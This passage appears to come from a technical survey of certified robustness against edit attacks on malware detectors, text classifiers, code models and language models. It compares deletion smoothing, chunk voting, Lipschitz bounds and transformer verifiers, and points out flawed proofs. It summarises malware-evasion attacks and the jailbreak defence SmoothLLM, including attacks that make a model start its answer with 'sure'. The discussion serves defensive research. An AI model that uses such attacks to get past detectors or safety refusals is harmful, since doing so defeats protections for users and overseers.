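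### Why deletions are enough

Random deletions also protect against insertions and substitutions. The proof compares the original x and an altered version x′ through their longest common subsequence z, the longest sequence obtainable from either by deleting elements. For `int k = 0;` and `const int n = 0;`, z is `int = 0;`. The original has one token outside z (`k`), and the altered version has two (`const` and `n`).

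A copy of x loses all d of its elements outside z with probability a = pᵈ. A copy of x′ loses all e of its own with probability b = pᵉ. In both cases the copy is then a random selection from z, with the same distribution whichever program it came from. Let q be the share of these copies that vote for the winning label. The other copies of x add at most 1 − a to its vote share m, so

m ≤ aq + 1 − a.

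The other copies of x′ may all vote against the label, so its share on x′ is at least bq, and therefore at least

(b/a)(m − 1 + a).

A substitution leaves one element outside z on each side. After r substitutions, a = b = pʳ, and the bound becomes m − 1 + pʳ. Huang and colleagues prove that this is the worst case of their bound when the attacker may use all three edits. The label survives if the bound is at least a threshold v, which is 1/2 when the classes have equal thresholds. The certified radius is therefore

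r = ⌊log(1 + v − m) / log p⌋.

For m = 0.99, the radius is log 0.51 / log p, rounded down, where p is the probability of deleting each element. Deleting 90% of the elements gives a radius of 6, and deleting 99.5% gives 134. A perfect vote would leave the first radius at 6 and raise the second only to 138, so a radius of 128 requires deleting about 99.5% of the sequence. To certify even one edit, p must be at least one half.

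If the attacker can use only one kind of edit, the radius depends on which kind. After r insertions the vote share is at least mpʳ, which for m = 0.99 and p = 0.9 again gives a radius of 6. After r deletions it is at least 1 − (1 − m)/pʳ, which gives a radius of 37. The table of radii in the RS-Del paper swaps these two cases because it counts the edits that turn the altered sequence back into the original. A reader who took its insertion row as the radius against an attacker's insertions would therefore claim a radius of 37, when only 6 is proved.

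### Malware detection with almost everything deleted

Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del on MalConv, a shallow convolutional network that reads the raw bytes of a Windows program, up to two megabytes of them. They trained it on files with randomly deleted bytes. For each test file they used 1,000 copies to choose the label and 4,000 to bound its vote share, with a 5% chance of error per certificate. Trying every file within 128 edits would take more than 10³⁰⁸ queries. On one of their two datasets, the undefended network was right on 98.9% of files, and RS-Del gave these results:

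| Bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median radius in bytes | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

At a deletion rate of 99.5%, 91% of the files were classified correctly with a certificate for 128 bytes. The median radius of 137 is exactly what 4,000 unanimous votes give at that error rate, so nearly all copies of a typical file received the same classification. RS-Del did worse on the other dataset, where its accuracy with 99% of the bytes deleted was 86.9%, compared with 98.9% for the undefended network.

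Deleting 99.5% of a one-megabyte file still leaves about 5,000 bytes. Huang and colleagues suggest that the signs of malware are redundant, or that they survive deletion as byte frequencies do. But 137 bytes is only about 0.06% of the median file's length.

They also compared RS-Del with a version of Levine and Feizi's masking, whose certificates cover substitutions only. At equal rates of deletion and masking, RS-Del had higher certified accuracy at every radius, although its certificates cover more kinds of edits. RS-Del's bound is also slightly tighter for the same vote share. Training on masked files converged more slowly, and the team suggests that such files are harder to learn from, which may explain RS-Del's higher accuracy. Deletion also shortens the input, so one pass over the training data took about 6 minutes with 90% of the bytes deleted, compared with 28 minutes with 90% masked.

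Attackers want malware to pass as harmless and rarely want the reverse, so the team also tried unequal thresholds. If 5% of the votes are enough to call a file malicious, an attacker has to make more than 95% of them benign. With 99.5% of bytes deleted, the median radius rose from 137 to 578 bytes for malicious files and fell to 10 for benign ones. The team adjusted the base classifier to keep false alarms at 0.5%, and the share of missed malware stayed near 7%.

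A disassembler translates bytes into machine instructions, so edits can be counted in instructions instead of bytes. When RS-Del deleted whole instructions at a rate of 99.5%, accuracy was 96.8% and the median radius was again 137, counted mostly in instructions. Replacing an instruction of several bytes then counts as one edit. The count depends on how the disassembler divides the altered file, so an edit that makes it decode the following bytes incorrectly counts as more than one.

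The tests against real attacks used a deletion rate of 97%, which limits the radius to at most 22 bytes. The table gives the share of malicious files that got past each detector on each of the two datasets.

| Attack | Typical edit distance | Undefended | RS-Del |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change header fields | 17 bytes | 0.6% / 1.0% | 0% / 0% |
| Move code to a new section | 17.2 KB | 73.8% / 94.1% | 56.7% / 74.5% |
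| Overwrite unused space | 34.7 KB | 57.9% / 96.0% | 85.3% / 43.9% |
| Append parts of benign files | 2.1 MB | 99.2% / 76.2% | 54.1% / 100% |

Only one of these attacks has a typical edit distance within the certified radius, and it rarely succeeded even against the undefended model. RS-Del made some of the larger attacks less successful and others more successful, and its certificates don't cover any of them at these distances.

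### Voting by chunks

Attacks on executables often write one long block, because most other bytes cannot change without breaking the program. Gibert, Le and colleagues (2024) use this constraint in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*. They cut a file into consecutive chunks of z bytes, classify each chunk separately and take the majority vote, counting ties as malicious. Because they classify every chunk, the vote is exact and the certificate is deterministic.

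A patch that overwrites P consecutive bytes touches at most

Δ = ⌈P/z⌉ + 1

chunks. Each of them can switch sides, which reduces the majority's lead by two, so a lead of 2Δ is enough for a certificate. With chunks of 512 bytes, a 5,000-byte patch touches at most 11, and "malicious" must lead by 22.

For appended bytes, Gibert and colleagues require a lead of only Δ votes, reasoning that these bytes add new chunks without changing the existing votes. This lead is one vote too small if the last chunk is partly filled. Suppose the vote is 6 to 4 for "malicious" and the last chunk is half full. Appending z bytes gives Δ = 2, so the rule issues a certificate. But the new bytes can flip the last chunk's vote to benign and add another benign chunk, making the vote 5 to 6. Padding the file to a whole number of chunks first removes the error.

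Padding also deals with content inserted between sections of the file. Gibert and colleagues extend the header and every section to a multiple of z, so a new section does not shift the boundaries of the old chunks. For MalConv with 512-byte chunks, certified accuracy was as follows:

| Size of the change, as a share of the file | Overwritten patch | Inserted block |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
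| 20% | 88.2% | 93.7% |
| 30% | 80.5% | 91.6% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 88.5% |
| 50% | 0% | 85.6% |
| 90% | not reported | 43.1% |

These changes are hundreds of times larger than those RS-Del certifies, but the attacker has to keep them together. Changing 128 scattered bytes can affect 128 chunks, which is more than half of a 100-kilobyte file. The certificate also does not cover inserting one byte in the middle of a section, which shifts every later chunk of that section. Huang and colleagues object to DRSM, a similar scheme that Saha and colleagues proposed in 2023, because many published attacks are not confined to one patch. An attacker who can insert a block as long as the file itself can also outvote the original chunks.

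On 500 malicious files, an attack that combined several kinds of insertion cut undefended MalConv's detection rate from 94.2% to 33.0%. The chunk-based version detected 85.2%, and 81.6% had a certificate. Gibert and colleagues report only 66.0% for RS-Del, but they deleted 3% of the bytes, whereas its inventors deleted at least 90%. At 3%, even a unanimous vote has a radius of 0, so the comparison is weak evidence about RS-Del as published.

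### A certificate on features instead of bytes

In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) smooth a list of 2,381 numbers computed from the file, such as byte frequencies and header values. They make 50 copies of the list, and in each copy they set 20% of the feature groups to zero and add Gaussian noise to 10% of the remaining features. They then calculate a radius from the vote with a formula like Cohen's for images.

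That formula requires noise on every feature, but here most features keep their exact values. Suppose a classifier calls a file malicious if one feature is below 0.50, and its value is 0.49. The value is unchanged in 72% of the copies, zero in 20% and noisy in 8%, so the classifier labels about 96% of the copies malicious. With the published settings, the formula gives a radius of about 0.2. Raising the feature by 0.02, which is within that radius, flips the labels of the 72% and changes the final label, so the certificate is unsound.

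The attack experiment is also weak evidence. Giri and colleagues rewrote malware with a tool that changes the code but preserves its behaviour. Their undefended classifier still caught 99.80% of it, and the smoothed one caught 99.86%. The two differed clearly only when they added random noise to the features, which an attacker may not be able to produce by editing a program. Even a sound radius in feature space would not translate into a number of edits, since one edit to a file can change many features.

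### Deletion rates that follow the length

*CERT-ED* applies RS-Del's mechanism to the tokens of English text. Huang and colleagues point out that its certificates also cover edits from attacks that insert words, unlike earlier certificates for text. CERT-ED uses one deletion rate for all texts, which suits long ones poorly. A 500-word review may still be clear with 95% of its words deleted, while a ten-word sentence would usually have one word left or none.

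Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, therefore let the rate rise with the length n. Their basic rule is

p(n) = max(p_min, 1 − k/n),

which keeps about k tokens of a long text whatever its length. The minimum rate p_min prevents short texts from getting a radius of zero. A second version, AdaptDel+, sorts texts into groups by length and searches for the best k in each.

The earlier proof does not apply directly, because an insertion now changes the deletion rate as well as the text. If the rate differs between x and x′, the copies drawn from z no longer have the same distribution, since one program keeps more tokens on average. The new proof weights the copies by how many tokens they keep and assumes the votes fall in the least favourable way. If the rate depends only on length, the certifier can check each combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions instead of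 each altered text.

The mean certified radius for RoBERTa, a transformer, rose by more than 50% on average across four English datasets, and ordinary accuracy fell by at most 2 points. The abstract reports an improvement of up to 30 orders of magnitude in the number of texts covered. For a text of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, that is only about five more edits, because each further edit multiplies the count by up to ten million.

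### Bounding the change per edit

A deterministic alternative limits how much one edit can change the network's output. If each edit changes the margin between two labels by at most G, and the margin is g, then g/G edits, rounded down, cannot reverse it. G is a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on the change in output per unit of change in input. This method is faster because one run of the network gives both the label and the radius.

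*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* applies this idea in a method called LipsLev. Its network looks up an embedding for each character, applies a convolution and ReLU, and adds up the results over all positions. For one convolutional layer, the paper's constant is

G = (size of the difference between the two labels' output weights) × M(K) × M(E).

M(K) is the sum of the norms of the filter's weights. M(E) is the largest norm of any embedding or of the difference between any two embeddings. During training, LipsLev divides each layer by that layer's constant so that G cannot exceed 1.

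This restriction greatly reduces accuracy. On film-review sentences, unconstrained networks reached 87.2% accuracy and constrained ones 66.6%. On news articles, the best constrained network classified 74.8% correctly, and LipsLev certified 38.8% against one character edit and 13.9% against two. Trying every single-character edit showed that the network was robust on 62.1% of articles, but this took 29 seconds per article, compared with about a hundredth of a second for LipsLev.

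There is also a fault in the proof for insertions and deletions. The formula accounts only for the change in the edited character's own contribution to each window that the filter reads. This is enough for substitutions, but an insertion or deletion also shifts the neighbouring characters within those windows.

A long string of alternating `a` and `b` shows the problem. Let their embeddings be 1 and −1, and let a filter ten characters wide have alternating weights 1 and −1. Each window then gives 10 or −10, and ReLU turns the negative values into 0. Ten windows contain a given character in the middle of the string, and five of them give 10, for a total of 50. After someone deletes that character, the outputs of the nine windows that span the gap add up to 20. If the margin is this sum plus a constant, it changes by 30. But M(K) is 10 and M(E) is 2, so the theorem's bound on the change is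 only 20.

LipsLev's certificates are therefore proved only for substitutions. For a single layer, multiplying G by the filter's width gives a constant that also covers insertions and deletions. With the ten-character filters used on three of the four datasets, however, this would divide the radii by ten. The comparison with exhaustive search did not reveal the fault because the certified share never exceeded the true share.

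The paper gives three reasons the method does not extend to CodeBERT: a tokenizer can regroup the characters around an edit, transformers that read single characters instead perform poorly, and transformers have no finite Lipschitz constant in general.

### What one edit means in a program

Huang and colleagues mention source code as a motivation for RS-Del, but all the experiments above used executable files or English text. Renaming a variable that occurs nine times takes a programmer one command but counts as at least nine token edits, because each edit removes at most one occurrence of the old name. The radius of 6 from the example with p = 0.9 does not cover this renaming.

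A higher deletion rate would certify against more edits, but it would leave the model less of the program to read. The next table assumes a vote share of 0.99 and shows how much of the 47-token function `count_big` would be left.

| Change to cover | Token edits | Deletion rate needed | Tokens left on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any single token edit | 1 | 51% | 23 |
| Rename `i` | 4 | 85% | 7 |
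| Rename all three variables | 9 | 93% | 3 |
| Insert `if (0) { int t = 0; }` | 11 | 94% | 3 |

No detector can classify a function from three random tokens. Deleting 99.5% of the tokens, as in the malware study, would leave 79% of the copies empty. The method needs long inputs, and most functions are much shorter than a one-megabyte program file.

The certified set also contains many strings that nobody would submit. With a vocabulary of 15,000 tokens, about 1.4 million sequences lie within one edit of `count_big`. Most do not compile, and none consistently renames `i`, `k` or `a`, because each of those names occurs at least twice. Huang and colleagues accept such extra variants in malware detection because covering them only makes the certificate stronger than necessary. AdaptDel calls edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

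For vulnerability detection, the surplus is harmful because one edit can change the correct label, as replacing `i < 8` with `i <= 8` does in `count_big`. If each statement counts as one element, a single insertion can also change the label. For example, inserting `p = malloc(n);` between the two statements of `free(p); use(p);` repairs the flaw. A detector that classifies both versions correctly therefore cannot be certified against one insertion on the flawed version.

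The same conflict appears in the votes. At p = 0.5, the lowest rate that can certify an edit under equal thresholds, both statements of the flawed version survive in a quarter of the copies. In the repaired version, `free(p)` and `use(p)` survive without the statement between them in an eighth of the copies, which then look flawed. A lower threshold for "vulnerable" could separate a quarter from an eighth, but the margin would be too small to certify against an insertion. Random deletion therefore works much better for labels whose evidence is spread through a program, as it seems to be in malware, than for flaws that depend on two or three particular statements.

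### Tokens, statements or tree nodes

Where the label suits the method, the best unit for counting edits depends on the attack. Tokens work well for a few small, scattered changes, such as replacing `k++` with `k += 1`, but poorly for dead code, because the number of token edits grows with the length of the inserted code.

If the unit is a statement, inserting one counts as a single edit however long it is, and moving one counts as two. Deleting 80% of the statements gives a radius of 3 for a vote share of 0.99, and leaves 20 statements in a function of 100. Renaming still takes many edits, because it changes every statement that mentions the variable. In `count_big`, renaming all three variables alters every unit if the function's signature and the headers of `for` and `if` each count as a unit.

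Neutral placeholders can keep renamings from adding to the edit count if they are numbered after the deletions. If the preprocessor assigns `VAR0`, `VAR1` and so on before the deletions, inserting the table's dead statement after `int k = 0;` takes 15 token edits instead of 11, because `i` gets a new number at its four occurrences. The preprocessor can instead work out which uses belong to which variable, then delete statements, then number the variables that survive in each copy. If an attacker renames everything and inserts a dead statement, a copy that loses this statement then has the same distribution as a copy of the original. The proof through the common subsequence therefore covers any consistent renaming without counting it as edits, provided the inserted code doesn't change which variable any other name refers to. Nobody has tested this combination of placeholders and deletions.

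Syntax-tree nodes are better units when an attacker wraps code in new structure. Putting a long block inside `if (1) { … }` adds tokens at two distant places and, if whole compound statements are the units, replaces the block's statements with one large one. In a tree, it adds only a few nodes above the unchanged block. RS-Del's argument still holds if deleting a node passes its children up to its parent in the same order. Deleting every node that the two trees do not share then leaves the same tree or set of trees, and the bound m − 1 + pʳ follows as before. The base classifier would have to classify these fragments, which are usually not valid programs.

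## How tight the certificates are and what they cost on larger models

On a small perturbation space, one can measure exactly how much a certificate misses. For a code model, the procedure would be:

1. Set the budgets low enough to list every variant. With six names per variable, `count_big` has 216 consistent renamings.
2. Certify each test program, then run the model on all its variants. This gives certified and exhaustive accuracy.
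3. Attack the same programs within the same space to get attack accuracy.
4. Raise one budget at a time and repeat. Once enumeration takes too long, only certified and attack accuracy are left.

It is best to compare the results program by program, because totals can hide a faulty proof, as they did with LipsLev.

The gap between certified and exhaustive accuracy usually widens as the budgets rise. When the budgets rose from 1 to 3, ARC's certified accuracy fell more than twice as far as exhaustive accuracy, so a narrow gap at a budget of 1 is weak evidence that the gap will be narrow at 5.

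### Where the gap comes from

A certifier may decline a program that no real edit would break. There are several possible causes, and each needs its own comparison:

| Cause | Figures to compare | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The specification includes strings that are not valid edits | Exhaustive accuracy on the valid programs and on the whole specified set | Consistent renaming |
| The bounds are loose | Exhaustive accuracy on the specified set and certified accuracy | Tighter bounds, certified training |
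| Smoothing has to assume the worst base classifier that fits the votes | Exhaustive accuracy of the smoothed model and certified accuracy from exact vote shares | More information about the base classifier |
| The votes are only a sample | Certified accuracy from exact vote shares and from sampled votes | More votes |

Suppose a function has seven identifiers, each copy shows one of them and hides the rest, and the base classifier gives the right label whatever the visible name is. No renaming can then change the vote, so the true radius is 7. An exact count of the seven votes certifies a radius of only 3, because another classifier with the same votes might change its answer whenever it sees a new name. With 20 sampled votes, the lower bound on the vote share is 0.708 and the certified radius drops to 1. Taking 100 votes raises it to 3, the maximum for any number of votes.

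### The most a vote share can prove

Chen and colleagues prove that their bound, described earlier, is the best possible for any random alteration given only the vote share. The bound is calculated by assigning the correct votes first to the copies whose probability falls by the largest factor when the program is altered. A base classifier could vote this way, so any higher bound would be false for it.

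The choice of alteration still matters. For example, suppose a variable can have any one of five names. Each copy keeps the current name with probability 0.5 and otherwise uses one of the other four, chosen at random. The correct label gets 93.3% of the votes, and an attacker renames `buf` to `dst`.

| Name in the copy | Probability before | Probability after | Worst-case votes before | Worst-case votes after |
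|---|---|---|---|---|
| `buf` | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.125 |
| One of the three others | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| `dst` | 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.058 | 0.232 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 0.933 | 0.732 |

The label keeps at least 73.2% of the votes. If a placeholder replaced the name half the time instead, the bound would be 0.933 − 0.5 = 0.433, which is too low for a certificate. Chen and colleagues prove that random replacement is never worse than masking for the same vote share, as long as the replacement rate is not extremely high. But the advantage shrinks toward zero as the list of possible replacements grows. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, their GPT-4o detector had an average radius of 2.02 with random tokens and 2.00 with masks. Random names may also lower the vote share by causing more model errors than placeholders do.

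More information about the base classifier can improve the bound. Chen and colleagues suggest adding the vote shares on several reference inputs as constraints, but they have no efficient algorithm for this yet. A simpler method for renaming, which nobody has tested, is to run the base classifier on every possible copy. If each copy shows one of seven identifiers and each identifier has six permitted names, there are only 42 different copies, and the classifier's outputs on them determine the vote on all 279,936 renamed programs. If the classifier is right for every permitted name of at least four of the seven identifiers, no renaming can overturn the majority. With 1,000 names per identifier, this method takes 7,000 runs, or about 50 seconds at the speed of ENBECOME. If each copy shows two names, it takes 21 million runs.

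### When a few tokens carry the meaning

The task itself can limit the certified radius. Let K be the smallest number of tokens whose removal would take away all evidence for the correct label. For example, K is 2 if a harmful request needs both an action and a target. Changing K tokens can change the correct label, so a detector that is right about both versions can have a radius of at most K − 1. Chen and colleagues call this limit the Human Bound. They estimated K by hand for 50 harmful requests, and the average bound was 2.12. The GPT-4o detector's average radius is already 2.02, so better mathematics could add little there.

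Smoothing also puts a ceiling on the certified radius. If an alteration hides each token with probability β, it hides all K important tokens with probability β^K, and those copies contain no evidence for the label. The vote share is therefore at most 1 − β^K. Chen and colleagues repeated each request up to five times to test the effect of redundancy. At five repetitions, the Human Bound rose to 14.60, but the smoothing ceiling was only 7.96 and the certified radius 6.62 at a noise rate of 25%.

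With masking and an ordinary majority vote, this ceiling is severe. One substitution lowers the bound by 1 − β, so a certificate requires

1 − β^K − (1 − β) > 1/2, or β − β^K > 1/2.

No β satisfies this if K is 4 or less, so certifying a single substitution requires at least five tokens that are each enough to reveal the label.

Chen and colleagues get positive radii for short requests by using a threshold far below a majority. Their detector flags a request if its average score over the copies exceeds 0.000046, or about one harmful verdict in 22,000 copies. When they raised the threshold to 0.1, the average radius dropped to zero in the six configurations they examined. A low threshold also requires very precise estimates. At a noise rate of 10%, the detector must flag more than 99.9% of the copies to certify three substitutions, so the team used a million samples per request. With 10,000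 samples, the average radius for masking fell from 1.64 to 1.39. They chose the threshold using harmless requests but did not measure the false alarm rate on separate data.

For code, the ceiling depends on which tokens an attacker may change. Changing `<=` to `<` in the loop of `count_big` can repair a memory error, so K can be as low as 1. But valid renamings cannot repair the error, however many the attacker makes, so the Human Bound does not limit a certificate for renaming.

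The smoothing ceiling also disappears if the alteration hides only names, because the operator stays visible in every copy. Chen and colleagues attribute the ceiling to noise that treats all tokens alike, and they leave better noise as an open problem. Such noise is easier to design for code than for English, since a parser can separate names from operators. Detectors of swapped arguments are an exception because they use names as evidence, and renaming can change the correct label. For example, such a detector might flag `resize(height, width)` when the function expects the width first.

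### Attention and depth

Deterministic bounds do not depend on votes, but they work poorly on transformers. A self-attention layer computes query, key and value vectors for each token. The dot product of one token's query and another's key is a score. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the layer outputs a weighted sum of the values.

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first verifier for transformers and identified two difficulties. Self-attention multiplies numbers that may both be uncertain, whereas an ordinary layer multiplies an uncertain number by a fixed weight. After one self-attention layer, every position also depends on every other, so uncertainty about a single name spreads through the whole program.

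Linear bounds on a product enclose it between planes. If q and k both lie between 0 and 1, then qk ≤ q and qk ≤ k. For q = 0.9 and k = 0.1, the product is 0.09. The first inequality gives an upper bound of 0.9, and the second gives 0.1. Shi and colleagues always use a plane of the first kind, and the error enters the softmax and then every later layer.

They measured tightness by changing one word in short reviews. To get an upper limit on the radius, they tried every word in the vocabulary and recorded the embedding-space distance to the nearest word that changed the label. The table compares this limit with the radii they could certify, averaged over ten reviews from each dataset.

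| Layers | Yelp: nearest harmful word | Linear bounds | Intervals | SST: nearest harmful word | Linear bounds | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.005 | 0.483 | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.658 | 0.454 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 2 | 1.103 | 0.149 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.628 | 0.315 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 1.090 | 0.072 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.590 | 0.173 | 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The distance to a harmful word hardly changes with depth, but the radius certified with linear bounds shrinks by a factor of 2.6 to 6.7 between one layer and three. The radius certified with intervals shrinks several hundredfold or more with each layer. Not all of the gap between the distance and the certified radius is due to loose bounds, because the certificate also covers points within the radius that are not words, and some of these might change the label.

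Allowing two words to change roughly halved the radii. Shi and colleagues simplified the networks' normalisation to tighten the bounds. They did not attempt BERT because it was too hard to verify tightly.

Later verifiers have improved on this. DeepT (Bonaert et al., 2021) uses zonotopes and, according to *Are Transformers More Robust?* (2022), gains speed and precision by reducing the number of unknowns and using the fact that softmax weights add to 1. The 2022 paper computes the smallest harmful change exactly, which is feasible only for small networks. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) gives tighter bounds for the softmax, which verified more inputs on both images and text.

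The most recent of these verifiers, BuFFeT, chooses between the two planes or mixes them. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) replace the bound q in the example above with (1 − α)q + αk and adjust α for every product by gradient descent. The bound is sound for any α between 0 and 1. They changed one word at a time in tests on networks with one to six layers and on TinyBERT, a compressed four-layer version of BERT. With six layers, the certified radius was up to 3.6 times that of Shi and colleagues' method. But on SST, the average time rose from 11 seconds to 16 minutes.

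CodeBERT has twelve layers, and renaming `i` in `count_big` changes four positions at once, so these results are still some way from a certificate for renaming in a pre-trained code model. Liu and colleagues concede that a ball around an embedding may also contain few real words. If the ball contains no other permitted name, the certificate covers no renamings. They suggest starting from a box around the meaningful alternatives instead, but a box around all the names a programmer might choose would be much larger than the balls in their experiments.

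### What the methods cost

The times below come from different models and machines, so only large differences between them are meaningful. The times for 1,000 or more votes are estimates, scaled up from ENBECOME's time for 100 votes on the assumption that time grows in proportion to the number of votes.

| Method | Work per certificate | Time | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | about 2 runs of the network | 0.005 s | small networks, film reviews |
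| ARC | hundreds or thousands of interval steps for `count_big` | 0.17 s | LSTM, film-review sentences |
| Linear bounds | bounds for every layer, some by working backwards | 0.06 to 11 s | transformers with 1 to 6 layers, one word changed |
| Linear bounds with optimised planes | the same, repeated up to about 100 times | 3 s to 16 min | the same transformers |
| 100 votes | 100 runs | 0.7 s | CodeBERT |
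| 1,000 votes | 1,000 runs | 7 s | scaled |
| 10,000 votes | 10,000 runs | 72 s | scaled |
| 100,000 votes | 100,000 runs | 12 min | scaled |

Adding votes soon stops increasing how many renamings can be certified. For a function with 30 identifiers, five of them visible in each copy, 100 unanimous votes certify two renamings at an error rate of 0.1%. With 1,000 unanimous votes the number rises to three, and it is still three with 100,000. If only 95% of the votes agree, certifying three renamings takes about 2,000 votes.

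Cullen and colleagues point out that running time alone is a poor basis for comparison. The votes in smoothing are independent, so they can be spread over any number of processors, each needing only enough memory for the model. Interval methods can finish in a single pass, but they use much more memory and restrict the choice of network. VNN-COMP, a regular competition, uses shared problems to compare verifiers that compute bounds, but does not include smoothing.

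### Smoothing for large language models

Smoothing needs only a model's answers, so it also works for models behind a commercial interface. Wang and colleagues applied CluCERT to ChatGPT-3.5 with 1,000 altered copies per input. The average radius was 1.58 words for film reviews, 3.51 for news articles and 1.16 for school mathematics problems. CluCERT takes synonyms from a dictionary and a table of embeddings, which made it about 6.8 times as fast as an earlier method that uses a language model to fill in the hidden words.

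These radii are not proved. The method fills hidden positions with synonyms of the original words, which can reveal an attacker's change, as described earlier. In their appendix, Wang and colleagues also replace the correction factor in their theorem with the vote share, assuming that the model's answer is independent of whether a changed word is visible. ENBECOME's proof fails at the same step. The method also first uses a language model to remove words it rates as unimportant, and the radius counts only changes to the remaining words. An attacker who edits the full text may change which words the language model removes.

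The result for mathematics problems also conflicts with the ceiling on the radius. The theorem covers replacing any word, including "three" with "four", which normally changes the right answer. A model that solves both versions can't have a radius of 1 on such a problem. A certificate for mathematics would need a specification that rules out changes to the numbers, just as one for code has to rule out changes to the operators.

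SmoothLLM defends chatbots against jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce content it should refuse. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and takes a vote on whether the responses are harmful. It returns a response that agrees with the majority. Its original certificate assumes that an attacker's text stops working when k or more of its characters change.

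Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested that assumption on the seven-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna. The attacks' success rate fell roughly exponentially as more characters were changed, but did not reach zero. One of their fitted curves, 0.165e^(−0.112k) + 0.043, gives 9.7% for ten changed characters and levels off at 4.3%.

They therefore assume only that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once k of its characters have changed. In their example, the attacker wrote 100 characters of a 240-character prompt, and SmoothLLM changes 24 characters in each copy of the prompt. With k = 6 and ε = 0.05, the attack fails on each copy with a probability of about 93%, and a vote over ten copies blocks it more than 99.9% of the time.

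The weakness is that ε is estimated from known attacks, so the result does not cover a new attack that survives alteration more often. The estimate is also an average over many attack texts, while the formula needs a limit for each text. Suppose 5% of the texts survive every alteration and the rest always fail. The estimate is then 5%, but the vote fails on that 5% of texts however many copies are made. The result is a useful forecast for known attacks, but it is not a certificate in the sense used here.

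### Certificates that hold on average

Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, accept an average guarantee openly in exchange for lower cost. Their method, ProxC, works like this:

1. Run an ordinary smoothing certificate on a few hundred unlabelled inputs.
2. Alter each of these inputs once at random and record the model's confidence.
3. Choose the lowest confidence threshold at which few of the uncertified inputs would pass.
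4. In use, alter each new input once and approve it if the confidence is above the threshold.

The guarantee is that, on average, at most 5% of future inputs are both approved and given a label that an attacker has changed. The attacker may move each input by up to the chosen radius, so the threshold has to meet a limit stricter than 5% on unattacked inputs. For images with a noise level of 0.5 and a radius of 0.14, that limit is 2.7%, so at most 12 of 500 calibration inputs may be both uncertified and approved.

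On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, ProxC needed one run of the network for the certification step, compared with 1,950 for the full certificate. Including the votes for the label, the totals were 51 and 2,000. ProxC approved 56.1% of the images and the full certificate approved 70.1%. Running the full certificate only when ProxC rejected an input took 829 runs on average.

Zargarbashi and colleagues also tested ProxC on news articles, using CERT-ED as the full certificate. For one inserted token, ProxC approved 70.7% of the articles and CERT-ED approved 89.3%. For three, the figures were 23.9% and 61.8%. The estimated rate of false approvals stayed below 5%.

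The guarantee covers only the average error rate, so for code it may miss the cases that matter. If 20 of 1,000 functions are vulnerable, a 5% tolerance allows 50 false approvals, which could include all 20. The guarantee also assumes that the unattacked inputs resemble the calibration set, so it does not hold if an attacker chooses which functions to submit. Zargarbashi and colleagues state both limits and recommend the method for tasks that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing datasets or deciding when to run the full certificate.

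The correction can also be too large for names. If each copy shows one of seven identifiers, a single renaming can shift the approval rate by up to 14.3 points, so no corrected rate above zero would keep the approval rate below 5%. To do that, each name would have to be hidden in at least 95% of the copies.

### When the output is a program or a report

A model that writes code can give a different but equally good answer on every run, so it makes no sense to require the same output each time. Chen and colleagues suggest certifying a yes-or-no property of the output instead, such as whether a patch passes its tests or a report names the vulnerable function. A judge, which may be a test suite or another program, returns 1 if an output has the property and 0 if not. The smoothed quantity is the share of runs that receive a 1, and the certificate guarantees that this share stays above a threshold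 for every permitted edit.

How useful a certificate is depends on the property it certifies. Many jailbreaks try to make a model begin its answer with "sure", and one could certify that it doesn't, but Chen and colleagues note that this gives no protection against an attack with another goal. If the judge is available while the model is in use, one can also check each output directly. A certificate adds to such checks when the judge needs information that the user lacks, such as where the flaw is, or when the concern is that an attacker could make the model fail every time.

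With an agent, each vote is a complete run. Suppose an agent finds a particular flaw in 63% of its runs, and the program has ten identifiers, only one of which is visible in each copy. One renaming can then lower the vote share by up to 10 points, to 53%. To certify this with a 0.1% chance of error, the lower bound on the original vote share must exceed 60%, which takes about 2,500 runs. At ten minutes per run, certifying one program against one renaming takes 17 days of agent time.

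The copies must also run, because the agent may compile and execute them. Consistent placeholders keep the programs working, but deleting tokens at random does not. The alteration must cover everything the agent can read, including file names, comments and the version history, where the agent could otherwise find the hidden names. Chen and colleagues say certifying outputs may remain difficult in practice, and their own experiments were on detectors.

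### Does a certificate make a model secure?

Cullen and colleagues (2025) argue that a certificate gives the distance to the nearest change of label, but papers often present it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example. The two are the same only if the input is unaltered and the label is correct. If an attacker renames five identifiers and changes the model's label from "vulnerable" to "safe", the altered program may well have a certificate for three renamings, which would then certify the wrong label.

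Cullen and colleagues also argue that certificates can help attackers, who can skip the region where the label cannot change. A word like "guarantee" may also lead users to drop other protections. They conclude that the only reliable information a user gets is that an input has no certificate.

Defenders of certification have a good reply to the first argument if the attacker's budget is known. Suppose an attacker can rename at most three identifiers, and the program the model receives has a certificate for three. The original program is at most three renamings away, so the model gives it the same label, and the attack has not changed the result. Cullen and colleagues accept this, but add that the shared label may still be wrong. That objection concerns the model's accuracy, which one can measure separately.

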